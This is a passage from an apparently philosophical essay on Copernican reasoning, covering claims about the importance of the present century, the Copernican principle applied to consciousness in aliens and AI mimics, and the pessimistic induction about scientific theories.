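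Toby Ord suggested changing the prior so that early people start with a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill replied that the result would depend heavily on the reference class, and that such a prior would have led us to expect the most influential people to be in the past. He prefers to treat earliness as evidence. This disagreement matters less once both sides take our early position into account, because they then have to argue about the same causes.

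### The debate since 2020

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took the opposite side in his 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century*. He argued that AI able to automate science could radically change the world within decades. He also argued that no view of our place in history is modest, because even if humans take another 100,000 years to begin spreading through the galaxy, we live in the tiny fraction of the galaxy's history just before that happens. Since we know from growth rates and our early position that our time is unusual, he thought claims about its importance should not face an enormous burden of proof.

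We can answer the objection that our time can't be special by pointing out that we are early, but that doesn't show which of the next thousand centuries matters most. Karnofsky's case for this century therefore depends on his forecasts of AI.

MacAskill's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he wrote that few people who ever live will have as much power as we do to improve the future. This is compatible with his earlier paper, since a small fraction of a trillion trillion people could still be a great many. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force a series of decisions that would be hard to reverse. They urged people to prepare immediately, because some of these decisions would come too early to leave to more capable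 AI systems.

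## Whether humans are special in being conscious

A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as feeling a pinch or hearing a tune in its head. Scientists have many theories of what produces experience but agree on none of them. If aliens landed and began trading scientific knowledge with us, we would have no accepted theory for judging whether they felt anything.

Schwitzgebel and Pober think we could still give a reasonable answer by assuming that we are ordinary. Their Copernican Principle of Consciousness is that "among behaviorally sophisticated entities, we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness". An entity is behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, complex communication and complex cooperation, all at roughly the human level. These terms cover only observable behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober use "goal" as biologists do when they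 speak of the goals of bacteria without supposing that bacteria feel anything. Entities this sophisticated count as conscious by default, but the principle allows less sophisticated entities, such as dogs, to be conscious too.

*Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) rejects a simpler argument, that consciousness is the best explanation of sophisticated behaviour. People keep their balance while walking mostly without conscious control, and chess computers beat experts without being conscious. A sceptic could say that the aliens also build their spaceships without consciousness.

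The Copernican principle is compatible with only 10 per cent of sophisticated species being conscious, since we wouldn't have to be very lucky to be among them. Schwitzgebel and Pober want a stronger default, on which we treat any sophisticated alien as conscious unless we have a specific reason for doubt. To support it, they add a principle of symmetry: if some sophisticated species have experiences and others don't, there should be an important difference between them. We would have a specific reason for doubt if a species couldn't learn flexibly, or turned out to be solid wood inside.

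### From many species to many materials

In their May 2026 draft, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel use the principle to argue that consciousness is substrate flexible. A substrate is the material something is made of. Cups are substrate flexible because they can be made of glass or ceramic, though not air. The argument has three premises.

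1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of these species with substantially different substrates are conscious.
4. Therefore consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

The figure of a thousand assumes that the observable universe has about a trillion galaxies and that, over its history, one technological civilisation arises for every billion of them. Pober and Schwitzgebel call this rate extremely conservative. They cite a 2021 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues for a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one civilisation per galaxy. But the survey collected estimates, not observations, and the paper argues in its title that the timing of evolution "suggests intelligent life is rare". Lacki's prior also made it likely that we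 are alone in the observable universe.

Commenters on Schwitzgebel's *New Paper in Draft*, a post announcing the paper, complained that nobody has detected such a civilisation. One also suspected that the estimates assume what the argument is supposed to prove. That seems wrong, because the estimates concern civilisations with technology, whether or not their members feel anything. The lack of evidence is a weakness, but Pober and Schwitzgebel could reduce it by dropping the restriction to the observable universe, because they only want to show that something is possible, and a species too distant for us ever to see would show that equally well.

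In the second premise, two species have substantially different substrates if their basic chemical building blocks differ. Life on Earth makes its proteins from 20 amino acids. The same elements would allow about 10⁵⁴ other sets, and a partial search has found thousands that share some of the properties that make ours nearly optimal. In sulphuric acid, which forms clouds on Venus, silicon might play some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen play in our bodies, although it almost certainly couldn't replace carbon as the backbone of large molecules. A sophisticated organism would need billions of cells or something like them, including some that specialise in signalling. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could provide these.

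Nobody has found a living thing with any of these alternative chemistries. Still, if sophisticated species have evolved independently a thousand times, it would be surprising for all of them to use exactly our amino acids. This is the safest of the three premises, largely because it requires so little. Even aliens with brains much like ours would satisfy it if their proteins used a different set of amino acids.

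The third premise relies on the Copernican principle. Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 per cent of sophisticated species were, and less lucky if 20 per cent were. They therefore suppose that at least 200 of the thousand are conscious.

All 200 conscious species might still share our chemistry. Suppose that 900 of the thousand species do. If consciousness had nothing to do with chemistry, the chance that all 200 would be among those 900 is less than one in a billion. But anyone who thinks consciousness depends on chemistry will reject that assumption. Pober and Schwitzgebel answer with the symmetry principle and a second appeal to ordinariness. They argue that many substrates may support sophisticated behaviour, and that we have no reason to think ours is the only one that also supports consciousness.

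### Whether we would have to be lucky

The appeal to luck requires that consciousness be special, not just one of our peculiarities. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that it meets all three of their criteria for being special. Some philosophers consider it the most valuable thing in the universe. You would also be dismayed to learn that you would never be conscious again, but not to learn that you would never again weigh exactly what you weigh now.

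The philosopher Geoffrey Lee has suggested that aliens might have, instead of consciousness, some other property that gives their lives just as much meaning. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that their principle could cover whatever consciousness and such properties have in common. That would preserve the claim that we aren't privileged, but it would undermine the argument about substrates, because the aliens might have one of the other properties and not consciousness.

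If we are a random draw from the thousand sophisticated species, the probability that we are conscious is 1 if all of them are conscious and 0.001 if only one is. Our being conscious would then favour the hypothesis that all are conscious over the hypothesis that only one is by 1,000 to 1. If the rival hypothesis is that 200 species are conscious, the ratio is only 5 to 1, so our being conscious is weak evidence that most sophisticated aliens are too.

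But only a conscious being can discover that it is conscious. If we were bound to find ourselves among the conscious species, our evidence has probability 1 whether consciousness is common or rare, so it doesn't change the odds between those hypotheses. Similarly, we learn little about how common life is from finding it on our own planet.

Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss this objection. They say that if an "observer" has to be conscious, the principle implies only that we are not more conscious than other conscious beings, which is useless for their purposes. They therefore suggest counting every behaviourally sophisticated entity as an observer. This gives the principle the content they need, but it doesn't show that we should reason as if we could have turned out to be one of the nonconscious aliens.

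One point in their favour is that nonconscious aliens could also write philosophy and ask whether they were special in being conscious, so beings who ask this question need not be conscious. Schwitzgebel also imagines an outsider who tests one sophisticated species after another with a consciousness detector. If only humans passed, the outsider would be amazed. That is true, but the outsider could have tested any of the species, whereas we know the result only for our own.

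People who accept the self-indication assumption can ignore the objection, because on that assumption our existence already favours a universe with many conscious species. For everyone else, the selection effect greatly weakens the appeal to luck.

The symmetry principle is a better defence, since it doesn't depend on how we got our evidence. If one species in a thousand is conscious, something must distinguish it from the rest. Several philosophers and scientists think the difference could be biological.

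### Neurons, metabolism and life

The philosophers Tom Cuda and David Chalmers made the best-known argument that consciousness doesn't need our biology. They imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave normally throughout and never report a change, so presumably they would still be conscious at the end.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block object that no chip could do exactly the same job as a neuron. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on structures inside. Many changes build up inside the neuron before they affect its signals. Anything that reproduced all of this would probably have to be another neuron.

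Pober and Schwitzgebel accept the objection but think it shows at most that humanlike consciousness needs humanlike neurons. UC Riverside's summary of the draft compares consciousness to flight, which a bat is capable of even though it can't fly exactly as an eagle does.

According to Pober and Schwitzgebel, Block holds that only similarity to humans gives us sufficient grounds for attributing consciousness to anything else. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, quotes Block's observation that every strong candidate for consciousness depends on electrochemical processing in neurons. But these candidates are all related and come from one planet, so they would all have neurons whether or not consciousness requires them. This makes them a poor guide to what is possible elsewhere.

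Block's own proposal may be compatible with the draft's conclusion. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) explains it as the idea that consciousness may depend on both the brain's computations and the biological processes that carry them out. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Block, says Block is open to the idea that different chemical reactions could do the same physiological work. Block could then accept that aliens with unfamiliar amino acids might be conscious.

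Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. One possible requirement is autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. Godfrey-Smith has suggested metabolism as another. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that there are no clear positive grounds for thinking consciousness strictly requires either, and that many different chemistries could probably provide both.

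The second part of that reply also helps Seth. Every alien that evolved naturally is presumably alive and has some kind of metabolism, so Seth can consistently expect conscious aliens made of strange materials. The argument from alien species is therefore evidence against the view that consciousness needs our particular chemistry, but not against the view that it needs life.

That view has other problems. Its supporters disagree about which features of living things matter for consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general position but thinks Seth is probably wrong to build it on predictive processing, a theory that treats perception as the brain's predictions about its sensory input. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, notes that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living systems.

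### Machines built to imitate us

Today's AI systems can hold a conversation and plan, and Schwitzgebel and Pober do not insist that these systems are less sophisticated than humans overall. But the two philosophers still decline to presume by default that many of these systems are conscious, because of how people made them.

Their reason comes from mimicry in animals. The viceroy butterfly looks like the monarch, which is toxic, and predators avoid both. The viceroy's pattern evolved because predators avoid butterflies that look like monarchs, so anyone who knows this can't infer from the pattern that a viceroy is toxic. In general, a mimic has an observable feature because that feature resembles one in something else, the model, and because an audience treats the model's feature as a sign of something further. The audience needn't be fooled. Nobody thinks a parrot that asks for a cracker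 has mastered English, but people enjoy how much it sounds like a person.

A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic in this sense. When a person says the word, it is a sign that they intend to greet someone, but the toy says it only because its designers knew how children would hear it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that large language models are more complicated mimics. In the first stage of training, a model is rewarded only for matching patterns in human text. Its answers therefore depend on the texts, and would have been the same if the world had been different but the texts had not.

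When a language model writes that it is in pain, its training on human writing already explains the words. The same words from a child are good evidence of pain because children, even if they learn to speak by imitation, normally use words to express what they feel.

The mimicry argument doesn't show that language models lack experiences. A butterfly that mimics the monarch might produce its colours with a chemical that happens to be toxic, and a model might imitate us by acquiring states like ours. But we would need evidence other than the imitation to conclude that this has happened. The argument also weakens as training goes beyond imitation. Developers now also reward models for correct answers and successful actions, and Schwitzgebel and Pober say the argument would no longer apply to a model trained mainly by interacting directly with the world.

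Sophisticated machines create a difficulty for the Copernican principle. If we knew that they were not conscious, then sophisticated behaviour could occur without consciousness, and we might be special among sophisticated entities. Schwitzgebel and Pober offer three replies. We could assume that mimics are rare in the universe, leave them out of the comparison group, or stay agnostic about whether the machines are conscious. Agnosticism fits best with an argument that only removes a reason for belief. The assumption that mimics are rare is more speculative, though Schwitzgebel and Pober have some grounds for it. Mimicry requires a model, an audience and special pressures, and a civilisation that sends out robotic probes would presumably design them to explore rather than to mimic.

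### Objections to treating aliens and machines differently

Many people would prefer to apply the same tests to aliens and robots. *The functionalist case for machine consciousness* gives a reason. If consciousness consists in carrying out certain functions, it shouldn't matter whether a system acquired them through evolution, learning or training.

Schwitzgebel and Pober find it highly plausible that if an alien and a robot are alike in everything that matters for consciousness, both are conscious or neither is. But they argue that a system's history affects what we can infer from its behaviour, because we don't know what matters for consciousness and often don't know what is going on inside the system. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI Mimics and AI Children*, compares this to a film set. If a street was built to look like an old Western town, you don't infer that the saloon has bedrooms upstairs.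 Someone who went in and found the bedrooms could ignore the street's history, but nobody yet knows what to look for inside a language model.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that this kind of caution is inconsistent. We can't observe other people's experiences either, so if our confidence that they are conscious rests on behaviour and interaction, a machine that behaves in exactly the same way deserves the same confidence. But we also have other grounds for confidence in people, because we know that they have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did. The argument is a serious challenge only to someone who thinks behaviour is our only evidence.

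Shevlin grants that the behaviour of AI systems derives from ours, but thinks public opinion may come to matter anyway. In a survey of 300 Americans, only about a third flatly denied that ChatGPT could have experiences. Shevlin suggests that if specialists never agree, and many people sincerely treat their AI companions as conscious, consciousness may be partly a matter of interpretation. Shevlin also gives the best reason to doubt this: whether a lobster suffers in boiling water doesn't seem to depend on how we describe it.

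### Machines built for other purposes

The mimicry argument doesn't apply to every machine. Engineers design self-driving cars to drive safely and chess programs to win, and any resemblance to human drivers and players is incidental. Schwitzgebel compares the abilities of today's self-driving cars to those of bacteria, but he imagines a future robot dog that is as sophisticated as a real one and was not designed as a superficial imitation. He doubts that an alien made of bags of gas who examined and dissected both dogs would have any reason to consider only the biological one conscious.

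In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel says a defender of biology could reply that no ordinary computer could match even a frog's abilities, because they depend on something like metabolism. According to a Sorbonne Université course handout, Godfrey-Smith's view is close to this. He holds that what a system does depends on what it is made of, but denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, and differ in consciousness. Engineers can partly test the reply by trying to build a computer with a frog's abilities.

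The other reply is that a computer could match the frog in every ability we associate with consciousness and still feel nothing. No test of behaviour could settle whether it felt anything. Schwitzgebel thinks that anyone who accepts that aliens made of other materials could be conscious, but rules out computer chips, has to explain why. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly demands that critics specify which physical structure a simulation lacks.

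Pober doesn't accept that the burden of proof falls on the critics. In the AI section of the May 2026 draft, he and Schwitzgebel agree that their argument doesn't establish that chips can support consciousness. Pober assumes by default that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, while Schwitzgebel would stay open to any material that can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

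Pober's default is the more natural reading of his joint argument with Schwitzgebel. That argument supported consciousness in unfamiliar chemistries with evidence about how life might evolve, which doesn't extend to chips. To include chips, Schwitzgebel has to rely on the broader idea that sophisticated behaviour matters and the material doesn't, which Block, Seth and Godfrey-Smith dispute.

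## The argument that current theories will fall because past ones did

People have also applied Copernican reasoning to our place in the history of science. In 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote that every year brings discoveries that their promoters later admit were ridiculous mistakes. He concluded that our descendants will see some of what we call science as we see the scholastic philosophy of the Middle Ages. He could avoid this conclusion only by supposing that his century was an exception, which he called "a supposition we have no right to make".

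Tolstoy was joining a French quarrel over the "bankruptcy of science", which the philosopher Stathis Psillos recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. In 1889 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière had asked whether natural selection might soon be as forgotten as Descartes's theory that whirling matter carries the planets. The physiologist Charles Richet replied with an induction in favour of science. In 1823 two researchers had declared it almost certain that nobody would ever find the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later scientists had isolated haemoglobin.

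Both sides turned out to be partly right. Biologists still accept natural selection. Many physicists of the 1890s thought atoms were a convenient fiction, but Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin soon convinced most of them that atoms exist. But physicists gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves, which supports Tolstoy's claim that some, though not necessarily all, of the science of his day would fall.

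### Hesse's no-privilege principle

The argument returned in the 1970s as an objection to scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things such as electrons. The philosopher Hilary Putnam warned in 1978 that if the theoretical terms of fifty years ago referred to nothing real, we should expect the same of today's. Putnam was then a realist and hoped to block the argument by showing that old and new theories often refer to the same things.

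Mary Hesse had stated the central premise two years earlier as her no-privilege principle, that our theories are "as much subject to radical conceptual change as past theories". This is the principle of mediocrity applied to moments in the history of science. Scientists in 1700 and 1890 also had the most advanced science up to that time and thought their best theories were well supported. Nautilus' *An Overdose of Copernicus* likewise extends the Copernican principle from place to time: "You don't live in a special time."

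Hesse argued that successive theories of what the world is made of are all false. They conflict, so they can't all be true, and if none is privileged, they must be either all true or all false. But treating theories alike requires only that we give them the same credence. If four theories conflict, their credences can't add up to more than 1, so each can have at most 1/4. That makes the current theory improbable without ruling it out.

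In 1981 William Newton-Smith asked, "what is so special about the present?" He thought history supported the prediction that any theory will be found false within about 200 years. By that reasoning, general relativity, published in 1915, should be found false by 2115. Gott's rule is also Copernican, but it gives the theory a 111/200 chance, or about 56 per cent, of surviving past that date. The forecasts differ because Newton-Smith relies on how long earlier theories lasted, while Gott's rule uses only the current theory's age.

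Most pessimists don't say when current theories will fall. Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, compares them to a fortune-teller who predicts a misfortune without saying when, so that no client can ever prove the prediction wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, since an undated prediction can still be well supported. For example, we can be sure that a living person will die even if we don't know when.

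Like other Copernican principles, Hesse's is only a default assumption, and most of the later debate is about whether we have evidence that the present differs from the past.

### Laudan's list

Realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. The philosopher Larry Laudan attacked this link between success and truth in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He listed once-successful theories that we now consider false, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, the ether, caloric (a fluid that supposedly made things hot), and phlogiston (a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off). He suggested that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen whose terms do not.

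Many readers took this argument to be an induction from the falsity of past theories to the falsity of present ones. In *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, Saatsi (2005) instead reconstructs it as an argument that refutes an assumption by drawing out its consequences.

1. Assume that success is a reliable sign of truth.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Most past theories differ from them in important ways, so most past theories are false.
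4. Many of those past theories were successful.
5. Therefore success is not a reliable sign of truth.

As Saatsi points out, this conclusion could be correct even if every current theory were true. It removes one reason to believe current theories but gives no reason to think them false. The inductive version adds that most successful past theories were false and that current ones are no different, so any one of them is probably false too. Roush (2012), in *Pessimistic Induction*, agrees that Laudan's own argument was not strictly an induction.

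The philosopher K. Brad Wray thinks a single false but successful theory would be enough for Laudan's purpose. That is true if realists claim that all successful theories are true, but most claim only that success is good evidence of truth. Moti Mizrahi compares this to the link between flying and being a bird, which still holds even though kiwis can't fly. Laudan needs many good counterexamples to challenge this more modest claim.

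Some of Larry Laudan's examples of successful theories that were later abandoned are poor. Roush notes that doctors who relied on the humoral theory had little to offer against the plague except herbs and bloodletting, so the theory's success hardly compares with that of germ theory. But Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers have since compiled lists with more impressive cases. One is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. Bohr used the model to predict the spectral lines of ionised helium correctly, even though physicists have since abandoned the orbits.

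### True theories may once have been rare

Peter Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that a long list of successful theories that turned out false doesn't show that success is a bad test for truth. The list may be long only because there were so many false theories overall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that one theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 per cent of false theories succeed as well. Of 1,000 theories, 20 are true, and all of these succeed. The other 980 are false, and 49 of them succeed. The probability that a successful theory is true is therefore

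20 ÷ (20 + 49) = 0.29.

Most successful theories in this example are false, even though only one false theory in twenty passes the test. Success is still strong evidence, since it raises the probability that a theory is true from 0.02 to 0.29. The same test could also produce Laudan's ratio of six to one. If one theory in 121 were true, 5 per cent of the 120 false ones would pass, which is six false theories for each true one.

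If half of today's theories are true, then by the same test a successful one has a 95 per cent chance of being true. Lewis can therefore accept Laudan's history and still be optimistic about the present. But he needs a reason to think that true theories have become much more common, which is close to what the pessimist denies.

Saatsi also objects that nobody can say which false and unsuccessful theories to count. The count could include every proposal in a scientific journal, or only those of eminent scientists. Adding another 980 hopeless proposals to the example would lower the share of false theories that succeed from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Success would then look like a better test of truth, although nothing about the successful theories had changed.

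The same difficulty affects the realists' no-miracles argument. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* discusses a case in which one theory in 1,000 is true, and 95 per cent of true theories and 5 per cent of false ones are successful. A successful theory then has only about a 2 per cent chance of being true. To infer that a successful theory is probably true, realists also need to know how common true theories are, and Roush thinks this is impossible to estimate accurately.

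### Getting a fair sample

Laudan chose his examples because they were false, so his list has the same fault as the lists of humanity's demotions. In 2013 Mizrahi tried to avoid this fault by sampling at random. He collected 124 things called theories and picked 40 with a random number generator. Of those 40, about 72 per cent were accepted, 15 per cent had been abandoned, and the rest were still under debate. He also sampled 40 scientific laws and found that 12.5 per cent had been abandoned. He argued that if we extrapolate from these figures the way pessimists do from theirs, we should be optimistic.

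Random selection is an improvement, but it can't correct a biased pool. Theories that scientists abandoned long ago and forgot are unlikely to be in anyone's inventory. Mizrahi also counted theories as true if they are accepted now, but pessimists question whether scientists will go on accepting them. A chemist who drew a random sample in 1770 and used the same criterion would have counted phlogiston theory as true.

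Even a complete count could mislead. The philosopher Marc Lange, whose argument Saatsi explains, imagines that you join a company's ten-member board and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. You might expect most of your colleagues to be gone within a year, but nine members may have served throughout, with all 240 changes occurring in the one remaining seat.

Theories could show the same pattern. In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach considers 100 scientific fields, each of which accepts one theory at a time. If every field has changed its theory three times, scientists have rejected 300 of the 400 theories they ever accepted. They would also have rejected 300 of 400 if ten fields had changed their theories 30 times each and the other 90 had never changed theirs. Three-quarters of the theories failed in both cases, but in the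 second case we should expect most current theories to last.

To avoid this mistake, Lange says, pessimists have to show that at most past moments, most of the theories then accepted were false. This is harder than showing that most theories ever accepted were false. Saatsi replies that the objection doesn't affect Laudan's argument, because it involves no prediction about replacement. Saatsi is right, but the objection does count against anyone who uses Laudan's list to predict that today's theories will fall.

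### Most science is recent

The strongest evidence that the present is different comes from the growth of science. Fahrbach estimates that the number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. With steady growth of this kind, the share of all articles that appeared in the last n doubling periods is

1 − 1 ÷ 2ⁿ.

If the total number of scientific articles doubles every 20 years, it doubled twice between 1970 and 2010, so three-quarters of all articles published by 2010 appeared in those four decades. Fahrbach estimates that at least 95 per cent of all scientific work has taken place since 1915, and at least 80 per cent since 1950. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before most of this work began.

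Fahrbach then finds that almost none of the most successful theories have been abandoned over the last 50 to 80 years. His examples include evolution, the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases, and the existence of billions of galaxies. Park (2019), in *The Absolute and Relative Pessimistic Inductions*, adds that the theories of the distant past were too unlike ours to support the pessimists' argument, and that most of the theories scientists accepted in the twentieth century are still accepted.

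Wray answers that earlier generations could have said the same. In 1950 an optimist could have dismissed the failures before 1890 as unrepresentative, and in 1890 another could have dismissed those before 1830. Fahrbach's formula supports Wray because it gives the same result at any date. With a doubling time of 20 years, the most recent 60 years always contain seven-eighths of all the science done so far. The optimist of 1890 could therefore have made the same argument from the quantity of recent work, shortly before physicists discovered that Newton's mechanics fails at high speeds and inside atoms.

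But Fahrbach also relies on the stability of recent theories, and an optimist in 1890 couldn't have said that science as a whole had been stable. In the previous 60 years, biologists had given up the separate creation of species, physicists had given up caloric, and doctors were replacing the theory that foul air causes disease with germ theory. Newton's mechanics, though, had been secure for two centuries, so Wray's reply is much stronger against confidence in fundamental physics than against confidence in germ theory.

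Fahrbach's examples fit this division, because most of them are not claims about what the world is ultimately made of. His list includes "Sound consists of air waves," which would remain true if physicists replaced their whole theory of matter. Hesse's principle was about fundamental entities, which she thought were the part of science most likely to change.

The number of articles may also be a poor measure of evidence. Florian Müller argues that scientists usually establish a field's basic results quickly and then have to work much harder for each advance, so ten times as many articles needn't mean ten times as much support. Fahrbach also admits that he has no precise account of what makes a theory one of the most successful. Without one, it is tempting to stop counting a theory as highly successful once it has failed.

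### New methods and old habits

Roush offers a different reason to think that we are in a better position than our predecessors. Scientists keep inventing new methods, so the failures of people who used older ones are weak evidence of how reliable scientists are now. Similarly, the record of doctors before X-rays is a poor guide to how well doctors now diagnose broken bones.

Wray replies that the previous generation also "had instruments their predecessors could not fathom". Park calls this argument the relative pessimistic induction. It says that earlier theories fell even though they were better than the ones before them, so ours will fall too. Park objects that small improvements can add up to a large difference. Water at 99 °C is only slightly hotter than water at 98 °C, and neither boils, but one more degree is enough. This shows that the trend could end. But nobody knows how good a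 theory has to be to last, as we know the temperature at which water boils, so optimists still need some sign that a particular theory is good enough.

Pessimism about particular fields sometimes has better support. Fahrbach cites a review of 49 highly cited clinical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later studies that were at least as large and at least as well designed contradicted 16 per cent of the results and found weaker effects for another 16 per cent. We can reasonably expect new studies of the same kind to fail at a similar rate, because researchers produce them in much the same way. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, thinks that if pessimistic arguments from history have a future, it lies in local ones like this, and that adding them together won't justify distrust of science as a whole.

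### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed the strongest modern form of the argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, and this works only if they have thought of the right one. According to Stanford, they repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported just as well, which he calls unconceived alternatives.

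1. In the past, scientists typically overlooked serious alternatives to the theories they accepted.
2. We know this because later scientists thought of those alternatives and accepted some of them.
3. Today's scientists are no better at imagining every serious possibility.
4. Therefore there are probably serious alternatives to today's theories that nobody has thought of.

General relativity, for example, fits everything astronomers knew about the planets in 1800 as well as Newton's theory does, but no one had thought of it yet. Stanford's argument relies on ordinary scientific theories like this one, not on artificial constructions that philosophers design to match the evidence, such as Manchak's chains of copied spacetimes.

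This version avoids several earlier objections. Stanford doesn't need to know what fraction of all theories are true. He also bases the comparison between past and present on the human mind, which has changed far less than telescopes and laboratories have. More data and better instruments help scientists test the theories they have, but don't ensure that they will think of the right one.

Ruhmkorff points out that past failures can also count in favour of the current theory. When Hercule Poirot finds that five suspects have alibis, he becomes more suspicious of the others rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. Similarly, if only a few theories of some phenomenon are plausible, refuting one makes each of the others more likely to be true.

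But that depends on the right theory being among those that scientists have considered. Ruhmkorff illustrates the problem with an urn of 100 balls, of which one is red and the rest are white. The red ball stands for the true theory. There is a 10 per cent chance that it fell out through a hole before you began. You draw the balls one at a time, without putting them back, and they all turn out to be white. After 50 draws, the probability that the red ball is missing is

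0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18.

After 99 draws, it is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.92.

The last ball then has about an 8 per cent chance of being red, compared with less than 1 per cent for the first ball you drew. The failures have made red much more likely, but the last ball is still very likely white.

Ruhmkorff doesn't think the urn is a good model of science, because scientists never start with a full list of possible theories. The result also depends on the chance of a leak. If that chance had been only one in 10,000, the last ball would be about 99 per cent likely to be red. To apply the model, we would have to decide how much credence to reserve for theories nobody has thought of, which is itself difficult.

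Ruhmkorff's main objection is that Stanford's history shows only that scientists are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that any exist now. This is fair, but it only partly answers Stanford. If your smoke alarm often fails, that is no reason to think your house is on fire, but you can't rely on its silence either. Likewise, scientists' failure to think of a rival to their theory is weak evidence that there isn't one. To conclude that there probably is a rival, Stanford has to add that there usually was one in the past.

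He therefore still needs an induction from history. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes the argument as the old form of historical induction combined with the claim that evidence doesn't settle which theory is true. Psillos adds that new theories needn't be radical rivals of the old ones, since they often keep much of what came before.

Some critics try to turn the argument against its proponents. Mizrahi's *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* applies the same kind of induction to the history of philosophy. If philosophers have often overlooked serious objections to their views, there are probably unconceived objections to Stanford's view too. This is a good reason not to be certain of pessimism, but it doesn't show that current theories are true.

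### Whether the past resembles the present

The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule permits us to project the past into the future, and that every induction needs support from facts about its subject. We can learn the melting point of lead by measuring one pure sample, because all samples of a pure metal melt at the same temperature, but one sample of wax isn't enough to tell us the melting point of all wax, because its composition varies.

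In 2019 Elay Shech looked for facts that could support an induction over the whole history of science. According to Norton's *Small-r realism* (2026), Shech considered whether scientists of different periods and fields share methods, personal traits or ways of explaining things. He found too much variety in all of these to support either the pessimistic induction or Stanford's argument. Norton applies the same standard to Mizrahi's optimistic figures, and doubts that anyone can project a percentage from a sample of theories to all theories.

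Hesse's principle, that we should treat present theories like past ones unless we know of a relevant difference, can't fill this gap because past theories also differ among themselves. The records of humoral medicine and Newtonian mechanics would lead us to expect very different things of a modern theory, and the principle doesn't determine which record to use.

Stanford could reply that he has found a uniformity, since human imagination has always had limits. That is plausible, but limited imagination does more harm in some subjects than in others. We should expect scientists to overlook more possibilities about what happened in the first instant of the universe than about whether blood circulates. The uniformity supports caution about all theories, but not the same degree of caution about each.

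Psillos's more direct objection, which Norton considers perhaps the most serious, is that the pessimistic induction ignores the evidence for present theories. If a record of past failures were enough to make any theory improbable, however well supported, there would be no point in collecting evidence. Norton asks whether astronomers should doubt that the planets orbit the Sun because Ptolemy thought they orbited the Earth, or whether chemists should doubt that burning uses oxygen because their predecessors believed in phlogiston.

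A pessimist can answer that past scientists also had evidence, and that it often misled them. This is a good answer when the old and new evidence are of similar quality, but a poor one in Norton's examples. Engineers now send spacecraft to other planets, and chemists can weigh the oxygen that a fire consumes, while chemists who believed in phlogiston had nothing comparable.

Norton accepts in the companion chapter *Inductive Fallibilism* that some of what we now count as scientific knowledge will turn out to be false. To show that this is no reason for general distrust, he considers a 20-year-old American who can expect to live another 20,319 days. If she concludes every morning that she will survive the day, she will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. She is bound to be wrong once, but she can still reasonably trust the conclusion on any given morning.

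The comparison assumes that mistakes in science are as rare as last days, which pessimists dispute. Norton argues that we should judge each theory by its own evidence. He thinks the evidence for the expansion of the universe and for ordinary chemistry is very strong, while all theories of quantum gravity are still speculative. On this approach, we can still expect physicists to replace general relativity, but the best reason to expect it is that nobody has fully combined the theory with quantum mechanics. That reason doesn't depend on the failure of past theories such as phlogiston.

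## What survives when a theory is replaced

When physicists replace a theory, they usually keep many of its predictions and sometimes its equations. Mercury's orbit shows how this worked when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. The orbit is an oval, and its closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves slightly forward with each lap. Seen from the Earth, it advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

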